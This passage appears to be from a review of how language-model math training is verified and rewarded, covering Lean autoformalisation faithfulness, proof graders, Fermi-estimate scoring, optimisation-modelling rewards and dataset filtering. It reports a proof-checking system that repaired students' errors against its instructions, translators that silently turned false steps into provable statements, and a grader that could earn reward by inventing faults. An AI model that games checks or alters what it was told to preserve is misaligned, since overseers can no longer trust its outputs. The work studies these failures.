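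A translator that always either translates faithfully or correctly refuses would have to decide whether m exists. For a single n, showing that the equation has no solution means ruling out infinitely many combinations of values, which in general is as hard as the halting problem. Deciding whether any such n exists adds a second infinite search. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more unknowns, even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not decide this for every polynomial.

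The theorem is about a translator that must be right about every text in an infinite family. It doesn't make any particular text hard to translate, just as the halting problem doesn't prevent programmers from proving that a particular program stops. For the polynomial above, one line was enough. A translator can also avoid the question by writing "if m exists, then …" or by reporting that it can't tell. Anyone familiar with how mathematicians write can tell, without any search, that the extreme value theorem is about non-empty sets.

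### How often translation goes wrong

The errors researchers have measured have more ordinary causes. Most published scores for theorem-proving systems don't include these errors because the benchmarks supply the formal statement and test only the search for a proof, as Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation*.

The best evidence on real written proofs comes from *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), a study of a system that checks students' proofs in a university linear algebra course. The system turns each step of a proof into a Lean statement, tries to prove that statement, and translates it back into English so that the student can see how the system interpreted the step. Students submitted 137 proofs in 23 study sessions, and experts compared the steps with their translations.

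| Student's step | Number of steps | Unfaithful translations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 1.7% |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 | 18.8% |

Incorrect steps were therefore about eleven times as likely as correct ones to change meaning in translation. In 12 of the 40 unfaithful cases, the system had repaired a small slip. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) and so multiply two matrices whose sizes don't fit. Lean rejects such a product, so the system kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it. This put the transpose back, although the system had been instructed to preserve the student's errors. In other cases, it turned a vague step into a stronger claim than the student had made.

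The system almost never accepted an incorrect step that had been translated faithfully. The one exception was a step it had misclassified as a known fact and never checked. The weak point was the translation rather than the proof checking.

When the students read the English back-translations, they agreed with the experts on 83 per cent of the unfaithful steps. But they had written the steps and knew what they had meant, an advantage that someone reading a language model's proof doesn't have.

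In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested for such repairs on a much larger scale. They call turning a false step into a true formal statement "silent correction", and turning a true step into a false one "error induction". They took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had marked as correct, and had GPT-5.2 alter each one slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the translations. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, that translation can't be faithful, so nobody has to write a correct translation by hand for comparison.

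One false step concerned a number x with 3ˣ = 5 and contained 51 where the original had 45. Kimina, a model trained specifically to translate into Lean, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, including the wrong value. When translating the original step, Kimina had correctly declared x to be a real number.

All four specialised translators silently corrected many of the false steps. Goedel, which most reliably turned true steps into true statements, also corrected the most false steps on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models made such corrections less often, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more faithful overall than any of the specialists. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialists correct false steps because their training aims at correct Lean and gives them practice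 in writing statements that a prover can prove. That fits the results, though the general-purpose models were also much larger.

The test gives a lower limit on unfaithfulness because it can't detect a translation that turns one true statement into a different true statement, as version C of the extreme value theorem does.

*CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors that a translator can make into categories. The table lists some of these categories and why each matters.

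| Type of error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Not requiring a denominator to be non-zero | The statement covers cases that the author excluded |
| Wrong representation | "All eigenvalues are 1" becomes "the determinant is 1" | A weaker condition replaces the original |
| Wrong goal | The problem asks for a value, and the formal version only says that one exists | The proof can avoid the calculation |
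| Wrong type of number | Natural numbers in place of real numbers | Division rounds down, so 7/2 becomes 3 |
| Wrong grouping | tan²(π/9) becomes ((tan π)/9)² | The expression equals 0 |
| Incomplete translation | "Prove or disprove" becomes "prove" | The translator has already chosen an answer |

A translation can contain any of these errors and still compile. On 50 competition problems, a single attempt by Kimina was correct 38 per cent of the time. When Peng and colleagues let it retry until the result compiled, its accuracy rose only to 54 per cent.

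### How far formal checking now reaches

These error rates matter much less when experts read the formal statement, as they do for a famous theorem. Formal proofs of such theorems used to be extremely laborious to write, and Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that this changed only very recently. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Lean also played a major part in separate work on fluid equations by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

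The largest formal proofs are now far too long for anyone to read. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The result has 13 million lines. To trust it, a reader needs to understand only the one-line statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, because Lean checks the proof.

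The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, is a harder test. Its human proof is about 15,000 pages long. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes a formal version that took 24 days and revealed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. So formalisation can reveal flaws in a written proof, provided that somebody records where the formal version had to differ from it. The statement is also much longer than Fermat's because it has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a wrong definition could change the theorem.

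Definitions matter in the same way for VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. It implies that certain polynomials are easy to describe but take an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of it with a Lean version in November 2026. A reader has to check that the formal definition of computing a polynomial is the usual one, but this is a tiny fraction of the work of checking the proof.

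For these theorems, the difficulty of a proof no longer limits formal checking much, as long as people can vouch for a fairly short statement. But training needs enormous numbers of statements. Peng and colleagues built a collection of 285,957, and nobody will read them all.

### Letting a model judge

Peng and colleagues trained a model to judge translations so that they could filter their collection. They used 4,000 pairs of a problem and its Lean version, which experts had labeled as correct or incorrect translations. Half were correct. The model received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the expert's and its answer had the required format, and 0 otherwise. They then tested it and other models on 500 new pairs, again half correct.

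| Judge | Correct translations accepted | Wrong translations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 96.0% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 88.4% | 85.6% |

Training mostly made the judge stricter. It rejected more of the wrong translations but also more of the correct ones, and its overall accuracy rose only from 85.6 to 87.0 per cent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better judges.

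Even an imperfect judge helps a lot. When Kimina retried until its translation both compiled and passed a judge, 84 per cent of the results on the 50 competition problems were correct, up from 54. But repeated attempts also give wrong translations more chances to be accepted. The trained judge in the table accepts about one wrong translation in seven, and the translator could make up to 200 attempts at each problem. In a sample of 500 problems, 12.6 per cent passed on the first attempt and 52.8 per cent within 200. When people checked samples of the finished collection, between 69 and 100 per cent of the translations were correct, depending on where the problems came from.

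Bastounis and colleagues recount a worse outcome from spring 2026, when Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Meta had relied mainly on other models to check that the translations kept the original meaning. It reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book were done, but a member of the Lean community who went through them could not find a single accurate one. His comment comes from a discussion thread, not a systematic audit, but the checking models should have easily detected errors on that scale.

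Another approach is to leave the proof in ordinary language and train a model to grade it. The best-known example is DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025. Experts scored a set of written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, ½ for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a score s′. If the expert's score is s, then

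reward for the grader = 1 − |s′ − s|

A model trained to grade proofs can earn the full reward for giving a bad proof 0, even if the faults it lists are invented. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real, and made its rating part of the grader's reward. The average rating of the grader's reports, given by the second model rather than by mathematicians, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores remained as accurate as before.

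The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

If the model writes a hopeless proof, it can still score up to 0.24 by describing the flaws accurately, but it scores nothing if it describes the proof as perfect. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. With a great deal of computing time, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult competition for university students.

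Unlike Lean, such a grader checks the written argument itself, so it could in principle detect an error in any step, but it isn't guaranteed to. In the last rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts' scores with the combined verdicts of many runs of the grader and the second model, and reported that these verdicts agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. Even if the models agree with experts on average, they could still always miss one kind of gap. More runs would then keep labelling proofs with that gap as sound, and the proof-writing model would learn to produce them.

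## Estimation and the choice of a model

A proof starts from assumptions stated in the problem, but in estimation the solver has to supply many of the assumptions, and other people may reasonably choose different ones.

### How many piano tuners?

A Fermi estimate, which takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, is a rough figure built from guessed quantities. A classic example asks how many piano tuners work in a city of one million people. Suppose that one tuner does 1,000 tunings a year. Then

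tuners = people × pianos per person × tunings per piano per year ÷ 1,000

If each tuner does 1,000 tunings a year, a population of 1,000,000 with one piano for every 50 people and one tuning per piano a year needs 1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1 ÷ 1,000 = 20 tuners. With one piano for every 100 people and a tuning every two years, it needs 1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/2 ÷ 1,000 = 5. A program for either calculation runs without error and confirms any written solution that makes the same guesses.

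In the plank problem, the answer depended on an everyday fact about offcuts. Hardly anyone knows how many pianos a city has, so the solver has to guess. Tong and colleagues' scale, which penalises invented facts, would be a poor reward here because the task is to supply the missing numbers.

In *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) collected 928 such problems under the name realFP, each with an answer and a short program that produces it. One problem asks how many litres of water a school uses each week, and the program multiplies 7 days by 18 litres by 516 students to get 65,016. A model could match that figure exactly only by guessing that the school has 516 students. Kalyan and colleagues describe their solutions as just one potential way of approaching each problem.

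Majority voting has a similar problem. If eight rollouts estimate 5, 8, 10, 10, 12, 20, 25 and 40 tuners, the pseudo-label is 10, because two rollouts happened to give the same round number. The rollout that answered 12 then gets no reward, just like the one that answered 40.

### Scoring an estimate

A looser rule accepts any answer within a set tolerance of the reference. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, count an estimate as correct if it is within half a power of ten of the reference, a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. If the reference is 10, both 5 and 20 are correct, even though 5 would be wrong if the reference were 20.

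A graded score gives partial credit. The usual one for realFP, which *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) takes from Kalyan and colleagues, is

score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ · |log₁₀(A′/A)|)

where A is the reference and A′ the answer. Each power of ten of error costs a third of a point. If the reference is 20, an answer of 5 scores 0.80, 200 scores 0.67 and 20,000 scores 0.

A third approach asks for a range. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) had models give a lower limit L and an upper limit U for the power of ten of the answer. The range is supposed to contain the true value y with probability 1 − α. Its Winkler score, where lower is better, is

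(U − L) + (2/α) · (distance from y to the range)

The distance is 0 if y is inside the range. For a 90 per cent range, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds a penalty of 20. Raising U slightly adds a little width, but reduces the penalty by 20 times as much whenever the true value lies above U. Raising U therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance that the true value lies above it is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to lowering L, so the best range leaves out 5 per cent at each end, as a 90 per cent range should.

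These rules can reward different responses. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, the chance that the city has 20 tuners is 40 per cent, the chance of 5 is 30 per cent and the chance of 4 is 30 per cent.

| Scoring rule | Best response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 20 | It is the most likely single number |
| Within a factor of 3.2 | Anything from 7 to 12 | These are close enough to 4, 5 and 20 to pass every time |
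| Graded score | 5 | It is the median |
| 90 per cent range | 4 to 20 | A narrower range would miss the truth too often |

Under the tolerance band, the best response is a number that is certainly wrong. Someone who wants a rough figure may not mind, but they can only learn how uncertain the figure is from the range.

Models have been poor at giving such ranges. Epstein and colleagues tested mainly small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025, and the models' 99 per cent ranges contained the true answer only about 65 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 90, 95 and 99 per cent ranges contained it 63, 59 and 64 per cent of the time respectively, so asking for more confidence barely changed how often the ranges were right. Widening all the ranges by an amount calculated from questions with known answers largely corrected the shortfall. But both the correction and the score require true answers, so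 neither works in label-free training.

### Why thirty estimates are little better than one

If the errors in separate estimates were independent and centred on the truth, averaging would cancel most of them. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 realFP questions. They measured each answer's error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

error = μ + c + u

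Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the further error that all its answers to one question share, and u is what varies from answer to answer. If A is the variance of c and B the variance of u, the average of N independent answers has an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N

More answers reduce only the last term. For the typical model, A made up about 91 per cent of A + B, so using 30 answers instead of one lowers A + B/N by only about 9 per cent. On the study's main measure, the average size of the error, teams of 30 typically did 1.7 per cent better than a single answer and never more than 5.4 per cent better. If the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth, the improvement would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

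A label-free reward based on the average estimate would therefore mostly reinforce a model's existing error, much as voting does when the majority is wrong. Part of this error is systematic, since all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Mixing models helped a little, but no mixture beat the most accurate model in it. After three rounds of debate, the answers within a team were 93 per cent closer together, but the shared error had barely changed. Anyone who judged the estimates by their agreement would have become much more confident, even though the estimates were hardly more accurate.

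These models were fairly small and had extended reasoning turned off. A single answer was in the right order of magnitude on only 12 to 34 per cent of questions. The strongest current models should do much better, but the experiment did not test how much of their remaining error is shared.

### What a solver proves

Many practical decisions involve choosing the best plan within certain limits. Optimisation modelling turns such a decision into variables, an objective and constraints, which a solver can then process. Suppose a workshop makes x units of one product and y of another, earning 5 and 4 per unit, with limited labour and material:

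maximise 5x + 4y

subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, and x, y ≥ 0

If the products are divisible, like litres of paint, the best plan is x = 3 and y = 1.5, which earns 15 + 6 = 21. If they come in whole units, like tables, the best plan is x = 4 and y = 0, which earns 20. The solver correctly reports "optimal" both times, because it proves only that no plan is better under the model as written.

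Knowing what the workshop makes doesn't always determine which model to use. The workshop can't deliver half a table, but it can average one and a half tables a week by finishing on Monday what it started on Friday. The answer is 20 for a single delivery and 21 for a long-run average.

A wrong model can also have the right optimum. Adding a mistaken constraint that y ≤ 2 leaves the optimum at 21, since the best plan already satisfies it. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) notes that, in general, a correct optimal value doesn't guarantee a faithful model.

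### Solver feedback as a reward

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, trained a language model to write optimisation models and the code to solve them. The basic reward gives credit for using the required format, writing code that runs, and finding an optimum that matches the reference. A later stage of training adds a bonus for advanced modelling techniques, but only if the answer is correct. The average score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on five benchmarks rose from 37.6 to 62.1 per cent.

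The reference optima for training came from another vote. For each problem, a language model wrote solutions in ten different roles, such as different kinds of expert. Each solution earned points for how many of the ten shared its optimum, its direction (maximise or minimise), its number of yes-or-no variables and its number of other whole-number variables. If n₁ to n₄ are these four counts, the score is

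√n₁ + √n₂ + √n₃ + √n₄

and the highest-scoring solution supplies the reference. Suppose six of the ten treat the workshop's products as divisible and four as whole units. All ten agree on the direction and on having no yes-or-no variables, so the divisible version scores 2√6 + 2√10 ≈ 11.2 and the whole-unit version scores 2√4 + 2√10 ≈ 10.3. The reference becomes 21, and training then marks 20 as wrong.

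These extra features improve the vote. On OptMATH, a difficult benchmark, voting with them over five attempts by the seven-billion-parameter model gave the right answer 13.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for a vote on the optimum alone. But the vote still favours the more common model of the situation.

Ding, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *OR-R1*, trained a model on 3,000 worked examples and then used reinforcement learning on benchmark questions without reference answers. The reward depended on the format, whether the code ran, and whether the optimum matched the majority answer. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 64.6 to 67.7 per cent. In a separate comparison of rewards, the full combination gained 4.8 points, while rewarding only the format and working code gained 1.8. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from better programming rather than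 better modelling.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) developed StarOR, which searches through possible models of a problem and trains briefly on that one problem during the search. This allows a comparison between training on a voting reward and running the same search without training. The benchmarks are listed roughly from easiest to hardest, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | NL4OPT | MAMO Easy | MAMO Complex | IndustryOR | OptMATH | Average |
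|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 89.4 | 90.0 | 49.3 | 47.0 | 28.3 | 60.8 |
| Search and voting reward | 90.6 | 92.4 | 48.3 | 46.0 | 26.5 | 60.8 |
| Search and combined reward | 92.7 | 94.4 | 54.2 | 51.0 | 32.5 | 65.0 |

Voting helped on the two easy benchmarks and hurt on the three hard ones, as one would expect if voting strengthens whatever answer is already most common. But each loss was only one to three problems, so the losses could be due to chance.

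The combined reward also depends on the structure of the model and whether the code runs. The language model estimates a plausible range for the optimum beforehand, and answers outside that range receive a lower reward. This Fermi estimate could catch a workshop profit of 2,100, but it couldn't distinguish 20 from 21.

### Errors in the answer keys

All these scores depend on benchmarks that contain many errors. For *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), optimisation experts reviewed three of them four times over a month and found that 50 per cent of the problems in IndustryOR, 51 per cent in MAMO Complex and 41 per cent in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. The same model, with the same inference method, scored 40 to 60 per cent on the original versions and 70 to 90 per cent on the corrected ones. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) reports error rates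 of at least 54 per cent for IndustryOR and 26.4 per cent for NL4OPT. Some researchers now use only problems that have passed such checks, which left *OptiSkill* (2026) with 42 of IndustryOR's 100.

Some of the faults were wrong numbers, such as an optimal cost of 6 where the true optimum was 4. Others required the experts to make a choice. One problem had no objective, so they told the solver to minimise pollution. Another asked for minimum cost and maximum coverage at the same time, with no indication of how much extra cost was acceptable for a given gain in coverage.

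One correction shows how hard it is to write a definitive answer key. A company makes products A and B, which earn £30 and £10 per unit and take 6 and 3 hours to make. It has 40 hours a week and must make at least three times as many units of B as of A. A takes up four times as much storage space as B, and the company can store at most four units of A. The experts changed the answer from £146.67 to £160 and attributed the error to confusion between whole and fractional units. But both answers allow fractional units, and the difference between them comes from how the storage limit is interpreted.

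| Meaning of the storage limit | Fractions allowed | Whole units only |
|---|---|---|
| A and B share the space, so room for four As is room for 16 Bs | £146.67 | £140 |
| The limit applies only to A | £160 | £150 |

A solver would return "optimal" for all four. The original key arguably fits the text better, because the relative size of A and B matters only if they share the space.

### Checks that need no answer key

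An experienced analyst can often find a mistake in a model without knowing the right answer. For example, if the workshop gets more labour, its best possible profit can't fall. Li and Hai (2026) turned such reasoning into automatic tests in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*. A program changes a number from the problem, solves the model again and checks that the optimum moves in a permissible direction. The tests flagged none of the faithful models and caught 56.1 per cent of the main kinds of error that Li and Hai deliberately introduced.

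A wrong model can pass these tests, and Li and Hai prove that there are errors no test of this kind can detect. Both versions of the workshop pass, for example. When the first limit rises from 24 to 30, the optimum rises from 21 to 25.5 with divisible goods and from 20 to 25 with whole units. The tests also require knowing which numbers are limits and which are costs, and in practice a language model has to extract this from the text. Among flagged models whose optimum was correct, only 23.2 per cent of the flags pointed to real defects.

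Comparing a solver's output with the original problem can also reveal a mistake. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained their model to revise its work over several turns after seeing the solver's output. In one case, the plan rented no outside space even though it stored more goods than the warehouse could hold, and the model found that it had written an inequality the wrong way round.

Comparing the written mathematics with the code is less informative, for the same reason as in ordinary word problems. ORSMT, a system from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), uses a logic solver to check whether the two allow the same plans and rank them in the same order. When they differ, it can rebuild one from the other. Over 3,034 problems and six model sizes, these repairs raised the share of outputs where the two matched from 43.2 to 88.2 per cent. The share that both matched and had the correct answer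 rose only from 25.2 to 40.2 per cent. About 58 per cent of the matching outputs were correct before the repairs, but only about 46 per cent were afterwards. When the modelling step is wrong, rebuilding the code from the mathematics copies the error.

### When several answers are defensible

More evidence can settle some of these disagreements. For others, the answer depends on what someone wants the result for.

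| Choice | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| How many people own a piano | A household survey |
| How many pianos a tuner services in a year | Tuners' appointment books |
| Whether part-time tuners count | Whether the figure is for a business directory or a study of full-time jobs |
| Whether half a table counts | Whether the plan is for one delivery or a long-run average |
| Whether to minimise cost or pollution | The priorities of whoever has to decide |

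An estimate can in principle be rewarded if evidence can settle it, even if the evidence comes late. For example, someone could count the city's piano tuners and score earlier estimates against the total. But when the choice of model depends on the purpose, no later measurement will show that 20 was right and 21 wrong. Rewarding only one of those answers teaches the language model a convention, and following it consistently will make the language model look more accurate without making it better at modelling.

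*Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) counts an answer as correct if either the whole-number or the fractional optimum matches the reference. This avoids marking a defensible choice wrong, but it also accepts a fractional plan where the problem clearly requires whole tables. A better response to the workshop problem would be "21 if fractions are possible, 20 if not". A solver can confirm both numbers, but not whether these are the alternatives that matter to the workshop's owner.

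Mathematical modelling contests require such choices throughout. Teams get a deliberately incomplete description of a real situation and have a few days to write a report. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) describes the work as a chain in which teams make assumptions, build a model, solve it, test how sensitive the solution is to the assumptions, and make a recommendation. The piano tuner estimate is easy to test this way, since halving either the number of pianos or the frequency of tuning halves the answer, and halving both reduces it from 20 to 5.

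Researchers disagree about how to grade this work. *Sci-Mind* (2026) uses 111 past contest problems and scores each report from 1 to 10 for its analysis, rigour, practicality and discussion of results. *ModelingAgent* (2025) has language models judge reports in several roles, using the criteria of real contest judges. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* objects that language-model judges reward fluent prose, and offers 18 contest-style tasks that a program can check. But a program can test only what its writers decided in advance, which limits how much of the modelling a task can leave open.

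The same applies to simpler problems. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a problem that was unclear about fractions, they added a sentence to clarify it. This makes the answer key fair and lets a program check the result, but the model no longer has to identify the ambiguity or choose an interpretation.

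## How uncheckable problems drop out of training

People who build training sets sometimes keep an ambiguous problem by clarifying it, but more often they delete problems that a program can't mark, or rewrite them until it can. Training then skips any problem on which all of the model's attempts pass or all fail. In label-free training, a correct answer can also lose the vote among the model's answers because no program confirms it.

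### What dataset builders delete

Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Big-Math*, describe their rules for selecting problems in unusual detail. They combined 643,374 problems from existing collections and wanted only those with a single verifiable answer, either a number or a formula, that a model couldn't easily guess. The table shows how many problems matched each of their main filters, and some problems matched more than one.

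| Filter | Problems matched | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 | A model can guess the right option |
| Several parts | 87,984 | Nobody has settled how to reward a partly correct answer |
| Proof | 40,509 | There is no quick way to check a proof in ordinary language |
| Yes or no | 5,375 | A model can guess |

Albalak and colleagues also dropped 625 competition problems that contained code for drawing a figure, because they assumed a model would need to see the figure. They tuned the main filters to catch at least 98 per cent of unwanted problems and accepted that this would remove some good ones. In the end, 204,112 of the original problems remained. They regard proofs and multi-part questions as material for a later, harder version.

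He, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied similar rules when building *DeepMath-103K*. They discarded questions with no easily verifiable answer and questions whose answers were too long or intricate for a program to compare. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives proofs as an example of what they discarded. GPT-4o rewrote conversational questions to ask for one number or expression. The team then kept a problem only if three DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave the same answer and that answer matched the source's, if there was one.

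*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with WebInstruct, a set of about five million web entries on many subjects. It kept only entries with a human-written answer, then only those with a short answer that software could verify, which left about one million. *DeepVision-103K* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with 3.3 million school problems that come with images. It removed questions containing words such as "prove", "explain" or "describe", then those that had several answers or didn't need the image. This left 880,000 problems.

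The largest recent example is in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Russian company Yandex. Yandex extracted 980 million problems from web pages and kept about one million. The model learns from written solutions to these problems instead of attempting them for a reward, but the filters are much like those used in reward-based training.

| Dataset | Collected | Kept | Share kept |
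|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | 643,374 | 204,112, plus 47,010 rewritten | 32% |
| WebInstruct-verified | about 5 million | about 230,000 | 5% |
| DeepMath-103K | 2.87 million | 95,000, plus 8,000 from another set | 3% |
| DeepVision-103K | 3.3 million | 77,000, plus 26,000 visual puzzles | 2% |
| Alice AI's web problems | 980 million | about 1 million | 0.1% |

These totals exaggerate the effect of checkability, because the builders also removed duplicates, easy problems, benchmark questions or garbled text. The Alice AI pipeline's figures isolate the effect better. The pipeline had 78 million problems after selecting for competition-level difficulty, and 39 million after keeping only those that ask for a calculation and sending proofs, constructions and existence questions elsewhere.

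Filtering could remove an even larger share of textbook problems. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a test set of 300 textbook problems, of which 227 require a proof and only 50 a calculation. A rule that kept only calculations would remove five-sixths of the set.

Combining datasets doesn't necessarily restore what each one left out, because many draw on the same sources. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) counted 1,673,514 problems in 16 public collections for reinforcement learning in mathematics, of which only 1,197,691 were distinct. Researchers who use these collections often filter them again. *HeaPA* (2026) removed problems with non-numerical answers, very long questions or non-English questions, which reduced DAPO-Math-17k from about 17,000 problems to 14,000. The filter in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage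 Policy Optimization* (2026) kept fractions typed like 7/8 but dropped those written in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics. It also dropped intervals, symbolic expressions and answers with several values.

### Which of the four kinds survive

Proof problems are the kind most often dropped from training sets, but some sets include them. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a training set of about 5,000 olympiad-style proof problems with marking criteria instead of answers. Such sets need a different kind of reward and are still much smaller than the collections of calculation problems.

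Datasets for vision models keep diagram problems that have a single answer, but text-only datasets usually can't use them. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), for example, deleted every question with an embedded image.

Most everyday word problems stay in training sets because they normally have a number for an answer, and Big-Math contains tens of thousands of them. Problems with a missing fact are more likely to be removed. The cleaning process for *Aryabhata 2* used a language model to find and remove questions that lacked the information needed to solve them, and the Alice AI pipeline also removed underspecified tasks. This is sensible if the reward requires an answer, but it deprives the model of practice at noticing when a problem cannot be solved from the information given.

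Some competitions give partial credit for a close estimate. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, left such estimation questions out of their validation set because they don't suit exact matching. Albalak and colleagues found problems that included a scoring rule beginning "If the correct answer is X and your answer is Y". They deleted the rule and kept the problem, so an exact-match reward gives no credit for a close answer, even if the original rule did.

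### Rewriting a problem so that a program can mark it

The simplest rewriting changes only the form of the answer. *DAPO* (2025) reports that a language model changed the questions in DAPO-Math-17k so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c. An answer of (1 + √5)/2 becomes 8, which is easy to compare, but a wrong answer of (2 + √3)/3 would also become 8 and be marked correct. Such matches are probably rare, and the model being trained still has to do nearly all the original work.

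Rewriting a proof problem as a question with a definite answer can remove the need for a proof. Moshkov and colleagues collected 540,000 problems from a mathematics forum and had a language model rewrite the 260,000 proof problems among them in this way. For example, a request to prove that 3 is the only prime p for which p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime could become "Find every such p", which a model can answer without proving that there are no others.

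The new questions also had no answer key. Moshkov and colleagues treated the most common answer among the generated solutions as correct, as they did for another 90,000 problems whose answers they couldn't extract from the forum. About 65 per cent of the dataset therefore uses these majority answers, or pseudo-labels. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a dataset that came from the same pipeline but leaves the proofs out.

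Multiple-choice reformulation goes further and replaces the writing of an answer with a choice between answers. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, applied it to tasks such as creative writing and open-ended conversation. They began with about 20,000 prompts from existing preference datasets, each with a preferred response s⁺ and a rejected response s⁻. The model sees the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons about them and answers A or B. Then

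reward = 1 if the chosen letter belongs to s⁺, and 0 if it belongs to s⁻

A program can compute this reward even for a poem. But when the model trained only on such choices, its responses became very short. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a small amount of ordinary training, in which the model wrote its own responses and a reward model trained on human preferences scored them. This part had a weight of 0.1 and used 5 per cent of a prompt set.

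They compared the method with training on the reward model alone. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks for writing, conversation and following instructions.

| Model and prompts | Before training | Reward model alone | Multiple choice plus reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, general prompts | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| Same model, prompts from the preference data | 32.66 | 33.85 | 35.60 |
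| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, general prompts | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, general prompts | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The 1.75-point gain in the second row is a fairer measure than the headline gain of 3.29 points in the first, because both methods in the second row used the same prompts. The benchmarks also use different scales. The AlpacaEval score rose by 10.6 points, which accounts for almost half of the first row's gain. Extra preference data alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since a standard method that trained directly on the same pairs reached only 33.77.

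*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple choice to recover proofs and textbook answers that other dataset builders discard. GPT-5 removes a few important steps from a written solution and invents plausible but wrong replacements. The model being trained has to pick the original steps. The method produced more than 700,000 tasks. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model that had stopped improving on its old data gained 2.27 points across 15 benchmarks with the new tasks and lost 0.79 points without them.

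### What choosing leaves out

A model can earn part of this reward by guessing. Suppose it can identify the better of two responses 40 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise. It will be right 40 + 30 = 70 per cent of the time, so three in seven of its rewards come from guesses. With nine options, the format Lu and colleagues settled on, that share falls to about one in seven. Albalak and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions because of the same weakness. They had a model rewrite many of them as open questions, which produced Big-Math's extra 47,010 problems.

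Adding more options lowers the chance of guessing correctly, but the options still give away part of the reasoning. Someone choosing between 8 and 10 for the plank problem may wonder why the two answers differ and then think of the offcuts, a hint that someone who has to produce the answer doesn't get. Similarly, a model that fills a gap in a proof doesn't have to find the overall argument, because the steps on either side show where it is going.

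The quality of the correct option also depends on its source. In Zhang and colleagues' data, it is the response that a person or a model preferred, and both responses may be poor. If the two options for the piano tuner problem were 200 and 2,000, choosing 200 would earn the full reward even if it were also a poor estimate.

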